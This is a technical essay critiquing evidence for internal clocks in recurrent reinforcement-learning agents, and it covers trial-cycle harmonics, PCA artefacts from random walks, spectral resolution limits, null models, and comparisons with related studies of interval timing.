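Pednekar and colleagues recorded each agent's hidden state over the first 100 steps and applied PCA. The components oscillated with "multiple peaks within each cycle" and restarted after every delivery. They then took the Fourier transform of the first component, PC1, and marked the target frequency on each plot.

At target intervals of 7 and 10 steps, the single-task agents had peaks at or above the target frequency, while the dual-task agents had peaks below it. Pednekar and colleagues suggest that peaks at or above the target could reflect accurate or early timing, and peaks below it late timing, which would fit the agents' behaviour. They report no such pattern for 8 or 9 steps. Leakage might have weakened a peak at 8 steps, but it would have had little effect at 9.

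They conclude that "no clear link can be established" between the peaks and an internal timer. There is good reason to agree, because the frequency of these peaks depends on more than the agent's timing.

### The trial is longer than the interval

A cooking agent can't start the next interval as soon as the last one ends. It first has to deliver the soup, fetch an onion and return to the oven. If this takes k steps and the agent takes the soup out δ steps late, the trial cycle has a length of

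$$
L = T + \delta + k,
$$

and any signal that repeats once per trial has a basic frequency of 1/L. This is below 1/T even if the agent's timing is perfect. An agent that delivers soups more slowly has a longer cycle and a lower frequency, whether it loses the time at the oven or on the way to the counter.

Its harmonics can still reach the target frequency, as in the earlier example of a 16-step trial, or exceed it. Suppose delivering and fetching take seven steps and the agent always takes the soup out on time.

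| Target interval T | Trial cycle L | Target frequency 1/T | Trial frequency 1/L | Second harmonic 2/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 15 | 0.125 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 17 | 0.100 | 0.059 | 0.118 |

The second harmonic is at the target frequency for T = 7 and above it for the other three. In general,

$$
\frac{2}{L} \ge \frac{1}{T} \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \delta + k \le T,
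$$

so the second harmonic stays at or above the target frequency as long as the agent spends no more than T steps of each trial on everything other than the cooking time itself. Once the agent becomes slower than that, the harmonic drops below the target.

This could produce the pattern Pednekar and colleagues found even if the agents had no clock. An efficient single-task agent would have a peak at or above the target frequency, and a slow dual-task agent would have one below it. At T = 10, an agent with 53% as many soups would have a cycle of about 32 steps instead of 17, which puts its first three harmonics at 0.031, 0.063 and 0.094, all below the target of 0.100. The multiple peaks within each cycle also fit this explanation, because a curve that rises and falls twice per trial has a strong second harmonic. The explanation doesn't show why the pattern is missing at 8 and 9 steps, but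 the strength of each harmonic depends on the shape of the curve, which may differ between trained agents.

### A rhythm from the observations

The trial cycle can enter the hidden state through what the agent sees. In every trial, the oven turns on and off, the agent picks up an onion and later a soup, and its position changes as it walks between the counters. In the dual task, the number display also switches on for four steps. An LSTM that received these inputs would repeat roughly the same pattern in every trial even if it didn't track time.

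Recurrent networks readily take on the rhythm of their input. *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009) describes a simulated network of 1,000 neurons whose activity is chaotic without input. Its power spectrum then falls smoothly with frequency and has no peak. A weak input that oscillates at 5 Hz adds a periodic pattern to the chaos, and a stronger one makes the activity fully periodic. An analyst who saw only the activity under the stronger input would find a clear rhythm, even though the network produces none without input.

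According to the mathematical analysis in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2009), the input also produces power at its own frequency and its harmonics. Some input frequencies entrain the network more easily than others, even though its activity has no peak at those frequencies without input. Differences in peak height between agents with different target intervals might therefore reflect how strongly each network responds to the rhythm of its trials.

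Those networks had random connections, unlike a trained agent. But *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks? (2020)* reports a similar contrast in trained LSTMs that generated text. Their hidden state fell into a repeating cycle when they received words as input, but settled at a single fixed point when they received none. These LSTMs were trained on a different task from the cooking agents, so the result shows only that an LSTM can have a rhythm that disappears without input.

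The timing of the restarts in the cooking agents also suggests that the observations caused them. The components began a new pattern after each delivery, but the oven timer doesn't start until the next onion goes in, several steps later, so a clock for the oven would have to restart then. At delivery, the soup disappears from the agent's hands and its next goal changes, which is enough to explain a sudden change in the hidden state. A smaller change when the onion goes in could still come from a clock.

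PC1 is also a poor place to look for a clock in this agent. All the information the agent uses to choose its movements has to pass through the LSTM, including where it is and what it's carrying. This information changes a lot during a trial and may account for most of the variance in the hidden state.

### Where a working clock would peak

A missing peak at 1/T would be no better evidence that the agent lacks a clock. For example, a unit could be a perfect oscillator for T = 10. When the onion goes in, the unit completes one cycle of a sine wave in ten steps, and the agent takes out the soup at the end. The unit then stays at zero for seven steps while the agent delivers the soup and brings another onion.

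The unit's activity repeats every 17 steps, so over a whole number of trials it can have power only at multiples of 1/17. Its two largest peaks, at 0.059 and 0.118, are nearly equal in height, and it has no power at 0.100. A signal that followed only the agent's position would have peaks at the same frequencies, so the positions of the peaks can't show whether the unit is a perfect timer or just tracks the agent's position.

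A more informative test would line up the hidden states by the number of steps since the onion went in, using only trials in which the agent stands still at the oven. The agent's observations are then identical at every step (in the dual task, only after the number display has switched off), so any steady change in the hidden state must come from the network itself. An untrained LSTM also drifts, so the analyst would need to run the same comparison on a network with random weights.

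An analyst could test whether the agent uses this information by replacing its hidden and cell states at step 3 of cooking with those from step 6 of another trial in which the agent stood in the same place and had the same observation. If the agent then started checking about three steps early, averaged over many trials, it would be using time information stored in those two vectors. If its checks stayed on schedule, the time information would have to come from somewhere else, such as its movements after the swap.

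### When one step is less than a bin

Even if the agents produced one interval immediately after another, 100 steps would be too few to show a small timing error at T = 10. An agent that was always one step late would have a period of 11 steps, which moves its peak from 0.100 to 0.091. The bins are 0.010 apart, so the shift is only about nine tenths of a bin. More generally, an extra step changes the frequency of a rhythm with period P by

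$$
\frac{1}{P}-\frac{1}{P+1}=\frac{1}{P(P+1)},
$$

and the recording needs at least P(P+1) steps for this to equal one bin. That is 110 steps for a period of 10. At T = 7 the shift would be 1.8 bins, so an error of the same size is easier to see when the interval is short.

The real situation is worse because the trial cycle is longer. If a trial takes 17 steps, a one-step delay moves the fundamental frequency from 0.059 to 0.056, a third of a bin. For that shift to span a full bin, the recording would have to last 306 steps, three times the length of an episode. The second harmonic moves twice as far, but still less than a bin.

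Fitting a sine wave can locate a single steady rhythm more precisely than the frequency bins allow, but it works less well if the trials vary in length, because this spreads each peak over a range of frequencies. The environment already records the exact step at which the agent takes out each soup. Only large differences in speed would show up clearly in these spectra, and an agent can be slow for many reasons other than a poor sense of time.

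### Comparing the peaks with the soup count

Pednekar and colleagues didn't check the trial-cycle explanation against the number of soups, though this would be simple to do. An agent that delivers six soups at regular intervals in 100 steps should have a peak near bin 6, with harmonics near bins 12 and 18. The match won't be exact, because the episode usually ends in the middle of a trial. The target frequency for T = 10 is at bin 10 regardless of how many soups the agent delivers.

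Pednekar and colleagues published each agent's average number of soups over 25 episodes, but the best comparison would use the number delivered in the same 100 steps as the spectrum. If the peaks of all eight agents fell near multiples of their soup counts, the trial cycle would be enough to explain them. A peak near the target frequency that matched no multiple would be more interesting. At some speeds, this check can't separate the trial cycle from a continuous rhythm. For example, an agent that delivers five soups in 100 steps has its second harmonic at bin 10, where a continuous ten-step rhythm would also appear.

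In that case an analyst could change the length of the trial without changing the cooking time, for example by making the agent stand still for four steps after every delivery. A 17-step trial would then last 21 steps, and its second harmonic would move from 0.118 to 0.095, more than two bins. A continuous rhythm at 0.100, independent of the trials, would not move. A clock that restarted with each onion would still move with the trial cycle, so this test can only detect a continuous rhythm. A peak that did not move could also be a product of PCA rather than of the network.

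## Oscillations that principal component analysis creates from random data

Principal component analysis (PCA) can turn data with no rhythm into smooth waves. The simplest example is a random walk, in which each position is the previous one plus a random step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to such a walk in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), because researchers were using PCA to plot how a network's weights change during training. A recurrent hidden state can also resemble a random walk, since it carries over part of its previous value at every step.

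### Half-waves from a random walk

Take a walk of n steps in a space with far more than n dimensions. Its k-th principal component follows the curve

$$
z_k(t) \propto \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right).
$$

Over a walk of n steps, PC1 completes half a cycle, PC2 one cycle and PC3 one and a half. In general, the k-th component has a frequency of k/(2n) cycles per step.

The derivation starts with the n × n matrix $G=\tilde X\tilde X^{\top}$, which measures how similar the positions at any two time steps are. Its eigenvectors are the component curves themselves, up to scale. The positions are running sums of the steps, and in a space with very many dimensions, random steps are almost exactly at right angles to one another and almost equally long. The randomness therefore drops out of G, and what remains depends only on the summing. Taking differences undoes the sums and turns the eigenvector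 equation for a curve u into

$$
2u_t-u_{t-1}-u_{t+1}=\frac{u_t}{\lambda}.
$$

This is a step-by-step version of the equation for a vibrating string, and its solutions are waves. The walk has two free ends, so the curves must be flat at both, which leaves only cosines that fit a whole number of half-cycles into the recording. Their eigenvalues, and the shares of variance that follow from them in a long walk, are

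$$
\lambda_k=\frac{1}{2\,[1-\cos(\pi k/n)]}\approx\frac{n^2}{\pi^2k^2},
\qquad
\text{share}_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.
$$

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein instead approximate the matrix by a circulant one, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. Strictly, this approximation describes a walk that returns to its starting point, which would have only whole cycles. The half-cycles in their formula are still correct for an open walk, and they appear in the simulation.

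The simulated walk had 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. Its first five components followed the predicted cosines so closely that the difference was mostly smaller than the width of the plotted line. Plotting one component against another gave Lissajous curves, the figures that two waves of different frequencies trace together. The result doesn't depend on the distribution of the steps, as long as the steps average zero, have finite variance and spread over many more directions than there are steps.

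The formula gives PC1 about 61% of the variance, PC2 15% and PC3 7%, although the walk has no preferred direction. Economists have the same problem with data that drift over time. *Spurious Factor Analysis* (Onatski and Wang, 2021) showed that a few components can absorb nearly all the variation in such data when no common factors exist, and that standard criteria for choosing the number of factors then support the wrong conclusion. A large first component is therefore weak evidence that a network has a simple mechanism. An analyst could also mistake PC1 for a counter, because it traces half a cosine, which moves steadily from one extreme to the other.

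### How closely a hidden state resembles a random walk

An LSTM forgets, whereas a random walk keeps the full effect of every past step. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a walk with forgetting:

$$
x_t=(1-\alpha)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t .
$$

Here ξ is the random step and 1/α is roughly the number of steps for which its effect lasts. In recordings of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost identical to those of a random walk when 1/α was 10,000. They began to differ visibly at 1,000 and were unrecognizable at 10. Clean half-waves therefore need a memory at least about as long as the recording. An LSTM cell could have such a memory if its forget gate is near 1, but not if the gate is half open.

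The oscillations can appear with fewer dimensions than the derivation suggests. The LessWrong forum post *the purposeful drunkard* plots random walks in 5, 25, 100 and 500 dimensions by their first two principal components. The five-dimensional walk looks random, but the 25-dimensional walk, which has 250 points, already shows a curve. An LSTM with 256 units recorded for 100 steps has more dimensions than time steps, but its units drive one another and may vary in far fewer independent directions.

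The post gives a first-hand example of this mistake. Curves like these in the output of a sampling algorithm led to the conclusion that the algorithm must be drifting in some hidden direction, but similar curves later turned up in pure random walks.

### Smoothness and time shifts

*Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that the effect is much more general. Oscillating components can appear whenever data change smoothly over time, or when the same brief signal occurs at slightly different times in different recordings, even if nothing in the data oscillates.

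Smoothness produces waves because PCA finds the few curves that capture the most variance, and these tend to be waves when the similarity between two moments depends only on how far apart they are. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, links principal components to Fourier waves in physical systems that have the same statistics at every location. Smooth signals have most of their power at low frequencies, so the slowest waves come first. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) compare this effect to a low-pass filter, which keeps slow changes and removes fast ones. They also note that researchers had long known that PCA produces Fourier components from natural images, which are smooth in space.

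Time shifts work differently. Suppose that every hidden unit responds to an event with the same single bump z(t), but unit i has its own strength $a_i$ and responds $\tau_i$ steps early. For small shifts,

$$
x_i(t)=a_i\,z(t+\tau_i)\approx a_i\,z(t)+a_i\tau_i\,z'(t).
$$

One component would describe all the units if there were no shifts. The shifts make PCA add a second component that resembles the slope of the bump, which rises above zero and then falls below it. Larger shifts add more components, with more swings. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this argument to explain why some components of monkey brain recordings looked like the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The neurons were recorded in different sessions, and the responses started at slightly different times from one session to another.

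Konstantin (2012) gave an even simpler demonstration in a blog post by drawing 50 random values, holding each for five steps, and making 1,000 randomly shifted copies of the resulting signal. PCA on these copies returned sine and cosine waves. In an LSTM, the response to an event such as an onion going into the oven could spread from unit to unit over several steps and produce waves in the same way, without an oscillator or any repetition.

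Each component of these waves has its own frequency, and the lower frequencies explain more variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), a study of what neural networks learn about nuclear physics, uses this pattern as a check. It argues that its components are meaningful because they have other structure, including a split between even and odd numbers of protons. For an agent, the warning sign is a series of components with half a cycle, one cycle, one and a half cycles and so on over the recording. A sustained oscillator with a smooth waveform, by contrast, usually produces two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart.

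Curves with this pattern may still be meaningful. A reply to *the purposeful drunkard* describes systems that develop in stages, where PC1 tends to follow progress through the stages and PC2 tends to turn at the midpoint of development, even when this is far from the midpoint in time. The commenter had proved only part of this idea and advised readers to treat it with caution, but it suggests a test for agents. In a random walk, PC2 turns at the middle of the recording, wherever the recording starts and ends. If the turning point stays with an event in the task when the analyst moves the start and end of the recording, the curve carries information about the agent.

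### Whether these waves can reach the target frequency

In a recording of 100 steps, the random-walk formula gives PC1 a frequency of 0.005 cycles per step and PC2 a frequency of 0.01. PC20 is the first component to reach 0.1, and it has only 0.15% of the variance. The artefact therefore can't explain a peak near 0.1 in a cooking agent's PC1. The random walk's PC1 has a frequency below the lowest nonzero bin, so its power spectrum is highest at bin 1 and falls from there. It has no peak at bin 10, which corresponds to 0.1, and the power there is about 0.6% of the maximum.

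This explanation doesn't fit the video agent's PC1 either, since the formula predicts half a cycle in 20 steps and PC1 completes one cycle every four steps.

The danger is greater when the recording is short compared with the target interval. Many experiments have one interval per trial, and an analyst may keep only the data from the start of the interval to its end. The recording then has n = T steps, and PC2 has a frequency of 2/(2T) = 1/T, the target frequency.

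| Length of recording | Component at the target frequency | Its share of variance in a random walk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 target interval | PC2 | 15% |
| 2 target intervals | PC4 | 3.8% |
| 5 target intervals | PC10 | 0.6% |
| 10 target intervals | PC20 | 0.15% |

When the Fourier transform covers only one interval of length T, even PC1 seems to have the target frequency. The bins are 1/T apart, so the target frequency is the lowest nonzero bin. PC1 completes half a cycle over the interval, and its frequency of 1/(2T) falls between bins, so most of its power appears in the target bin. Almost any slow change across the interval would produce the same peak.

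An analyst can distinguish this artefact from a real clock by changing the length of the recording. If the target interval is ten steps, PC2 of a random walk has a frequency of 0.1 cycles per step in a ten-step recording and 0.05 in a 20-step one, while a clock that keeps cycling every ten steps stays at 0.1. If the trial ends when the interval does, the analyst can shorten the recording instead. In an eight-step recording, PC2 of a random walk would still complete one full cycle, but a ten-step oscillator would complete only four fifths of one.

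Such waves can reach a high frequency in a long recording if every trial restarts the hidden state and sends it along the same smooth path. PCA may then find half a cosine within each trial, and the curve repeats with the trial cycle. The repetition is real, and PCA has only influenced the shape of the curve. The remaining question is what causes the repetition, as it was for the cooking agents.

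### Clocks that PCA hides

PCA can also miss a real clock. If a hidden state carries five unrelated signals, each larger than the clock and along its own direction, the clock is in PC6 and does not appear in the spectrum of PC1.

A single component can also mix several processes. Suppose two unrelated signals of equal variance, a clock and the agent's position, affect the hidden units in directions a and b that are 60 degrees apart. Principal components must be at right angles, so they can't match both directions. PC1 lies along a + b, with 75% of the variance, and PC2 lies along a − b, with the other 25%. Each component contains equal parts of clock and position. The spectrum of PC1 would have peaks from both signals, and an analyst could wrongly attribute them to one mechanism.

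Dyer and Kording point out that very different data can have the same principal components, so any result of dimensionality reduction is compatible with many explanations. More flexible methods don't necessarily help. Dyer and Kording cite evidence that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, can find them where none exist.

### Measuring the total power

Finding out whether a rhythm exists doesn't require PCA. Let $a_m$ be the list of the Fourier transforms of all d hidden units at bin m, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the d eigenvectors. The transforms of the principal components at that bin are $V^{\top}a_m$. Since V only rotates the axes, it can't change the length of this list:

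$$
\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left|(V^{\top}a_m)_j\right|^2=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|(a_m)_i\right|^2 .
$$

PCA therefore doesn't change the total power at each frequency, provided that the analyst keeps all the components. Adding up the spectra of the hidden units takes a few lines of code and avoids missing a rhythm because it is in a component that nobody plots.

If a clock affects only one of 256 units, random variation in the other 255 may hide its rhythm in the spectrum summed over all units, even though the rhythm is clear in that unit's own spectrum. It makes sense to check both the summed and individual spectra, with a correction for the number of units searched.

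### Spectral PCA

The total doesn't show whether the units share one coordinated rhythm or merely have power at the same frequency. Spectral PCA addresses this by finding components separately for each frequency band. *Rotated Spectral Principal Component Analysis (rsPCA) for Identifying Dynamical Modes of Variability* (Guilloteau, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2021) presents a version for climate data, where a wave may reach different places at different times. Ordinary PCA compares all locations at the same moment, so it often needs several components to describe one travelling wave. It has the same problem with hidden units that respond with different delays.

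For an agent, the calculation could use E episodes. If $a_m^{(e)}$ is the list of transforms at bin m in episode e, the cross-spectral matrix is

$$
S_m=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}a_m^{(e)}\,a_m^{(e)*},
$$

where the asterisk means that the list is transposed and its complex numbers are conjugated. Each entry records how strongly two units share a rhythm at that frequency and how far one lags behind the other. The eigenvectors of $S_m$ are patterns across the units. They contain complex numbers, so they give both the strength of the rhythm in each unit and its delay. The largest eigenvalue, divided by the sum of all of them, is the share of the power that belongs to a single pattern.

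With only one episode, this share is always 100%, because a matrix built from one list has only one pattern. Guilloteau and colleagues describe the general problem as a trade-off, in which dividing one recording into several segments gives more lists to average but makes the frequency bins coarser. They use wavelets, short waves that fade at both ends, to estimate the matrix more reliably. With a simulated agent, running more episodes is easier.

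Patterns of similar strength in the same frequency band can still mix. Guilloteau and colleagues separate them by rotating the eigenvectors towards patterns that vary smoothly in space. This step has no obvious equivalent for an LSTM, because hidden units have no spatial layout in which neighbours should behave alike. Spectral PCA also can't distinguish an internal clock from a rhythm in the observations, since both can involve many units with fixed delays between them.

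### Smooth noise as a null model

A peak is informative only if it is higher than the same analysis would produce without a clock. The simplest null model is noise that is as smooth as the hidden state. For each unit, the analyst fits one coefficient φ in

$$
x_t=\varphi\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t
$$

and generates many artificial recordings, with random steps ε that are correlated across units as in the real data. With φ between 0 and 1, a unit drifts smoothly but has no preferred rhythm. The artificial recordings then go through the same PCA and Fourier transform, and the real peak has to exceed, say, 95% of the artificial ones. This rules out smoothness, and the waves that PCA makes from it, as the whole explanation. It leaves open whether the rhythm comes from a clock, the observations or the agent's behaviour.

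The noise should match only the smooth part of the autocorrelation, which measures how strongly a signal resembles itself a given number of steps later. Matching the full autocorrelation would reproduce the whole power spectrum, including any peak. Phase randomization, a common way of making artificial data, preserves the spectrum exactly, so a unit's peak could never be higher than those in its own null model.

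Shuffling leads to the opposite error. A commenter on *the purposeful drunkard* suggests resampling the data to break up its correlations, then comparing the eigenvalues with those of the original. If this means shuffling each unit's values in time, it also removes the data's smoothness. With 256 dimensions and 100 steps, PC1 of a shuffled random walk has about 3% of the variance, compared with about 61% for the original, so the walk easily passes the test even though it contains no clock.

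The details of the null model can determine the result. In *Perplexity about periodicity repeats perpetually*, Re, Tosato and colleagues reject a claim that earlier studies of rhythms in human perception had extreme false-positive rates because, they argue, the claim rests on an incorrect null model for data without a rhythm.

Another option is an F-test, which compares the power of a sine wave at one frequency with the background around it. *Analysis of Dynamic Brain Imaging Data* applies one to a principal component of brain scans to track the rhythms of breathing and heartbeat. These rhythms were real but unrelated to the brain's own activity, so a significant result gives little information about where a rhythm comes from.

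The null model for any test has to include the analyst's choices. Someone who checks ten independent components at the 5% level has a 40% chance of finding at least one false peak. The online documentation for MNE, a software package for brain recordings, advises repeating the entire search on each artificial dataset if the analyst tuned the analysis on the data being tested. For an agent, that means choosing the component, recording length and frequency range for each artificial dataset in the same way as for the real data.

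Linking a component to an event in the task needs a different test. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated pairs of unrelated, slowly drifting signals and found that phase randomization, circular shifts and cross-validation could produce false positives in up to 100% of cases. One of the methods that worked best requires the experimenter to have generated one of the signals at random. The video agent's red frame meets this condition because its position varied at random. An analyst could draw many false positions by the same rule and check whether the hidden state changes more at the real position than at the false ones.

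### Networks without a learned clock

An untrained network is a stricter null model than noise because it has the same architecture as the trained one and can receive the same input. The analyst records everything a trained agent observes in an episode and replays it to networks with random weights. If their spectra have a similar peak, the rhythm of the observations can produce it without learning. If only the trained network has the peak, an untrained response to the input isn't enough to explain it, but training may have strengthened the network's response to useful observations, such as the agent's position, rather than created a clock.

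Random weights can also make this test too easy to pass, because training may lengthen an LSTM's memory for reasons unrelated to timing. Shuffling the trained weights within each matrix would keep their sizes but destroy most of what the network had learned. Repeating both the random-weight and shuffled-weight tests with several seeds would show how much the peak depends on the particular random draw or shuffle.

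The most relevant comparison is with a network trained on the same task without the need to keep time. In the kitchen, the oven could turn on a light when the soup is ready. The agent would still fetch onions and deliver soups, and its trial cycle could have the same length, but it wouldn't need to track the cooking time. If agents trained with and without the light had equally high peaks, the rhythm of the work would be enough to explain both. If the peak were higher without the light, and the two agents behaved alike, that would be evidence that the need to keep time had changed the hidden state. The agent with the light might still learn to time the soup, because knowing when the light will come on helps it return to the oven early.

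In the video task, even a real clock might not exceed this null model. If a visible mark appeared on every fourth frame, an agent could succeed by following the marks without keeping time, and its success would still guarantee power at 0.25. It would differ from an agent with an internal clock only once the marks were gone and the frames were constant, when it would lose its four-step rhythm and the other agent would keep it.

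## An agent that times by counting, and one that times by moving

In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), an LSTM agent reproduced intervals of up to 100 frames almost perfectly, but a search for a peak at the target frequency would probably have missed its clock. Another agent in the study had no memory and kept time by moving its gaze.

### The ready-set-go task

The agent watched a simulated screen and moved its gaze in small steps. At the start of each trial it looked at a central cross. A red "Ready" flash began the sample interval and a yellow "Set" flash ended it. The agent then had to let the same amount of time pass before its gaze reached a "Go" target elsewhere on the screen. Deverett and colleagues drew each sample interval at random from ten lengths between 10 and 100 frames, or about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds. The target interval T therefore changed from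 trial to trial, so the agent could not solve the task with one fixed rhythm.

The agent, which used a 128-unit LSTM, also reproduced intervals that were not in its training, including some outside the trained range, so it had learned a general rule rather than ten separate durations.

To see how the agent kept time, Deverett and colleagues reduced the LSTM's cell state to its first principal component (PC1). PC1 worked as a counter, rising steadily during the sample interval and then, from the Set flash, falling back to its starting value over about the same number of frames. After a longer sample interval, it fell from a higher value.

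PC1's turning point followed the Set flash at every interval length, which a random walk wouldn't explain, although PCA can turn one into a similar rising curve. The agent's movements are a more serious concern because it kept its gaze near the cross during the sample interval, then moved it steadily to reach the target on time. The falling half of PC1 may therefore partly reflect where the agent was looking. But PC1's height at the Set flash depended on how long the agent had just waited, whereas it would have been the same each time if PC1 only tracked the distance to the target. The cell state therefore did carry the elapsed time.

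### What a Fourier transform would show

Take a counter that rises by one at every step of an N-step recording. Its transform at bin m has the height

$$
|y_m|=\frac{N}{2\sin(\pi m/N)},
$$

which falls roughly as 1/m. The power falls as 1/m², so the spectrum slopes down from the lowest bin and has no peak at 1/T, unless the recording covers exactly one interval.

The spectrum of a counter that resets every T steps has a peak at 1/T and harmonics, like that of the earlier unit that counts 0, 1, 2, 3. The k-th peak is about 1/k as high as the first, as long as k is small compared with T. With T = 20, the second and third peaks are 51% and 34% as high as the first.

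The counter in this agent did something else again. It rose for T steps and fell for T steps, and the transform of such a triangle at any frequency f is

$$
|y(f)|=\left(\frac{\sin \pi fT}{\sin \pi f}\right)^{2}.
$$

At f = 1/T this is exactly zero. The rise and the fall each last one full cycle of that frequency, and their contributions cancel because their slopes are opposite. If the agent reproduced 50-frame intervals repeatedly without pausing, the largest peak would be at 0.01 cycles per frame, with nothing at the target frequency of 0.02. An analyst who checked only the target frequency would conclude that the agent had no clock, even if its timing were nearly perfect.

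The result could change if the analyst recorded the hidden state instead of the cell state. The hidden state can't exceed 1, so it may flatten the top of the triangle. The spectrum of a triangle cut off at half its height has a small bump near 1/T, with about 2% as much power as the lowest frequencies.

### Telling a counter from an oscillator

An oscillator and a counter that resets can both produce a peak at 1/T, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart. The waveform helps but isn't conclusive, because some oscillators build up slowly and drop quickly, much like a counter.

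Disturbing the network gives better evidence. Suppose that an oscillator moves around a circle, with coordinates cos θ and sin θ and θ = 2πt/T. A small push ε to the first coordinate moves the clock ahead by about

$$
-\frac{\varepsilon T}{2\pi}\sin\theta
$$

steps. The same push sets the clock back in the first half of the cycle and moves it ahead in the second. A counter that rises by s per step moves ahead by ε/s steps whenever the push comes. An analyst could repeat one push at many different moments and plot the change in the time of the next action. The plot would be flat for a counter and a wave for an oscillator. For the ready-set-go agent, raising PC1 should lengthen the reproduced interval by the same amount whether the push comes before or after the Set flash. Deverett and colleagues did not run this test.

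A third approach is to change T. *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs* (Zhou, Masmanidis and Buonomano, 2022) describes three ways one network can time both a short and a long interval. It can run through the same states at different speeds (scaling), run through them at the same speed and continue further for the long interval (absolute timing), or use unrelated patterns for the two intervals (stimulus-specific timing). If the activity repeats, scaling changes every frequency in its spectrum in proportion to 1/T. In the ready-set-go task, the rise has to use absolute timing, because the agent doesn't know how long the sample interval will be until it ends.

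Zhou and colleagues trained networks of 200 units to produce intervals of three and six seconds. When a constant input indicated the interval throughout the trial, the activity mostly scaled with the interval, and intermediate inputs produced intermediate intervals. When a brief cue indicated the interval, the activity patterns were more specific to each interval, and mixed cues produced intervals close to one of the two trained lengths. The timing strategy therefore depends on the task as well as the network. Both tasks required a ramping output, but most units fired in sequence and few ramped, so a ramp in an agent's output doesn't guarantee that the agent contains a counter.

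### When a ramp is part of a slow cycle

A rising or falling curve can also be a short piece of a slow oscillation. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, trained agents to pick the longest of three stimuli separated by delays of 30 steps. Their recurrent layer was a state-space model, in which each unit is a complex number that the network multiplies by a constant at every step:

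$$
h_i(t+1)=\lambda_i\,h_i(t).
$$

When λ has a magnitude of 1, the unit rotates around a circle at a fixed speed, and its real part is a cosine. A unit that makes half a turn during the delay looks like a ramp. A unit whose cosine peaks partway through the delay looks like a time cell, a neuron that fires at a particular moment in an interval. Faster units visibly oscillate. Lu and colleagues classified 62% of the units as ramping and 21% as time cells, although all of them followed the same equation.

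They then lengthened the delay from 30 steps to 100 without retraining. The units kept rotating, and the order in which they peaked changed. The same test would work on the ready-set-go agent. With sample intervals of several hundred frames, if PC1 were a true counter, it would keep rising until it saturated, and the reproduced intervals would level off. If PC1 were half of a slow cycle, it would turn back before the Set flash, and the agent would start to reproduce long intervals as shorter ones.

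Lu and colleagues also found that training changed the constants λ by only about 9%. Most of the rotation speeds came from the initialization, which they chose because it lets the agent store past inputs efficiently. An agent like this has peaks in its spectrum before training, so the frequencies of those peaks don't have to match any interval in the task.

### Ramps and oscillations in agents that don't need to time

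Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, compared two tasks, training 50 LSTM agents on each. In one, the agent had to choose which of two stimuli had lasted longer. In the other, it saw a stimulus on the left or right and had to choose the opposite side after a 40-step delay, which requires memory but no timing.

Both tasks produced ramping units and time cells, though the timing task produced many more ramping units. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell, and none met the criteria for a ramping unit. Finding time cells is therefore almost no evidence of learned timing.

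The ramps in the memory task probably came from how the agents learned. Each agent had to estimate its future reward, and with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 40 steps away counts for 0.67 of an immediate one. An accurate estimate therefore rises in a nearly straight line through the delay. When Lin and colleagues used separate networks to estimate reward and choose actions, the ramps appeared almost only in the network that estimated reward. The recurrent agents in *Chronocooked* used a shared network for both, as Pednekar and colleagues note, so a ramp in their hidden state could reflect expected reward rather than a timer that triggers the action.

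The network that chose the actions had oscillating units instead. No input arrived during the delay, so the network generated the rhythm itself, but the agent had no interval to time. Most units followed nearly opposite curves after left and right stimuli, which suggests that the oscillation stored which stimulus the agent had seen. Many of the agents with separate networks never learned the task, so this result comes from the minority that did. It is still a counterexample to the idea that a rhythm generated within a network must be a clock. Lin and colleagues also saw some oscillating units in ordinary agents when they stopped resetting the hidden state between trials.

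To test what the units contributed, they set ramping units, time cells or randomly chosen units to zero throughout a trial. Performance fell equally in all three cases. When they hid the units only from the later layers and left the recurrent activity intact, they had to remove many more units to reduce performance as much. Much of the units' importance therefore came from keeping the rest of the network running rather than from giving the output a time signal. In the timing task, a simple decoder read the elapsed time from the hidden state equally well whether the agent got the trial right or wrong, so the errors must have come from something other than the time signal that the decoder found.

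### Units that fire in sequence

Kabir, Mochizuki-Freeman and Tiganj (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning with time-scale invariant memory*, built a sequence into the agent instead of waiting for one to emerge. After an input pulse, units in a first layer decay exponentially at different speeds. A second layer combines them so that each unit rises and falls once, with a peak at its own time τ:

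$$
f_\tau(t)\propto t^{\,k}e^{-kt/\tau}.
$$

The peak times are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and units that peak later stay active longer, in proportion to τ. *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization* describes both kinds of cell in the brain, where the decaying ones are called temporal context cells.

This memory has fixed weights and helped the agents learn short and long intervals at similar speeds. After 100,000 trials of a simplified version of the ready-set-go task, agents with this memory were correct in 60% to 100% of trials at each trained interval. LSTM agents had mastered the shortest interval but were correct in at most 40% of trials at the others. Kabir and colleagues say longer training might have closed the gap.

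In a spectrum, a unit that fires once has no peak at a nonzero frequency. Its power at frequency f, relative to its power at zero, is

$$
\left[1+\left(\frac{2\pi f\tau}{k}\right)^2\right]^{-(k+1)}.
$$

With k = 8, the value Kabir and colleagues used, a unit that peaks exactly T steps after the cue has only 1.3% of this power at 1/T. The unit could mark the interval perfectly and still be very hard to detect at the target frequency.

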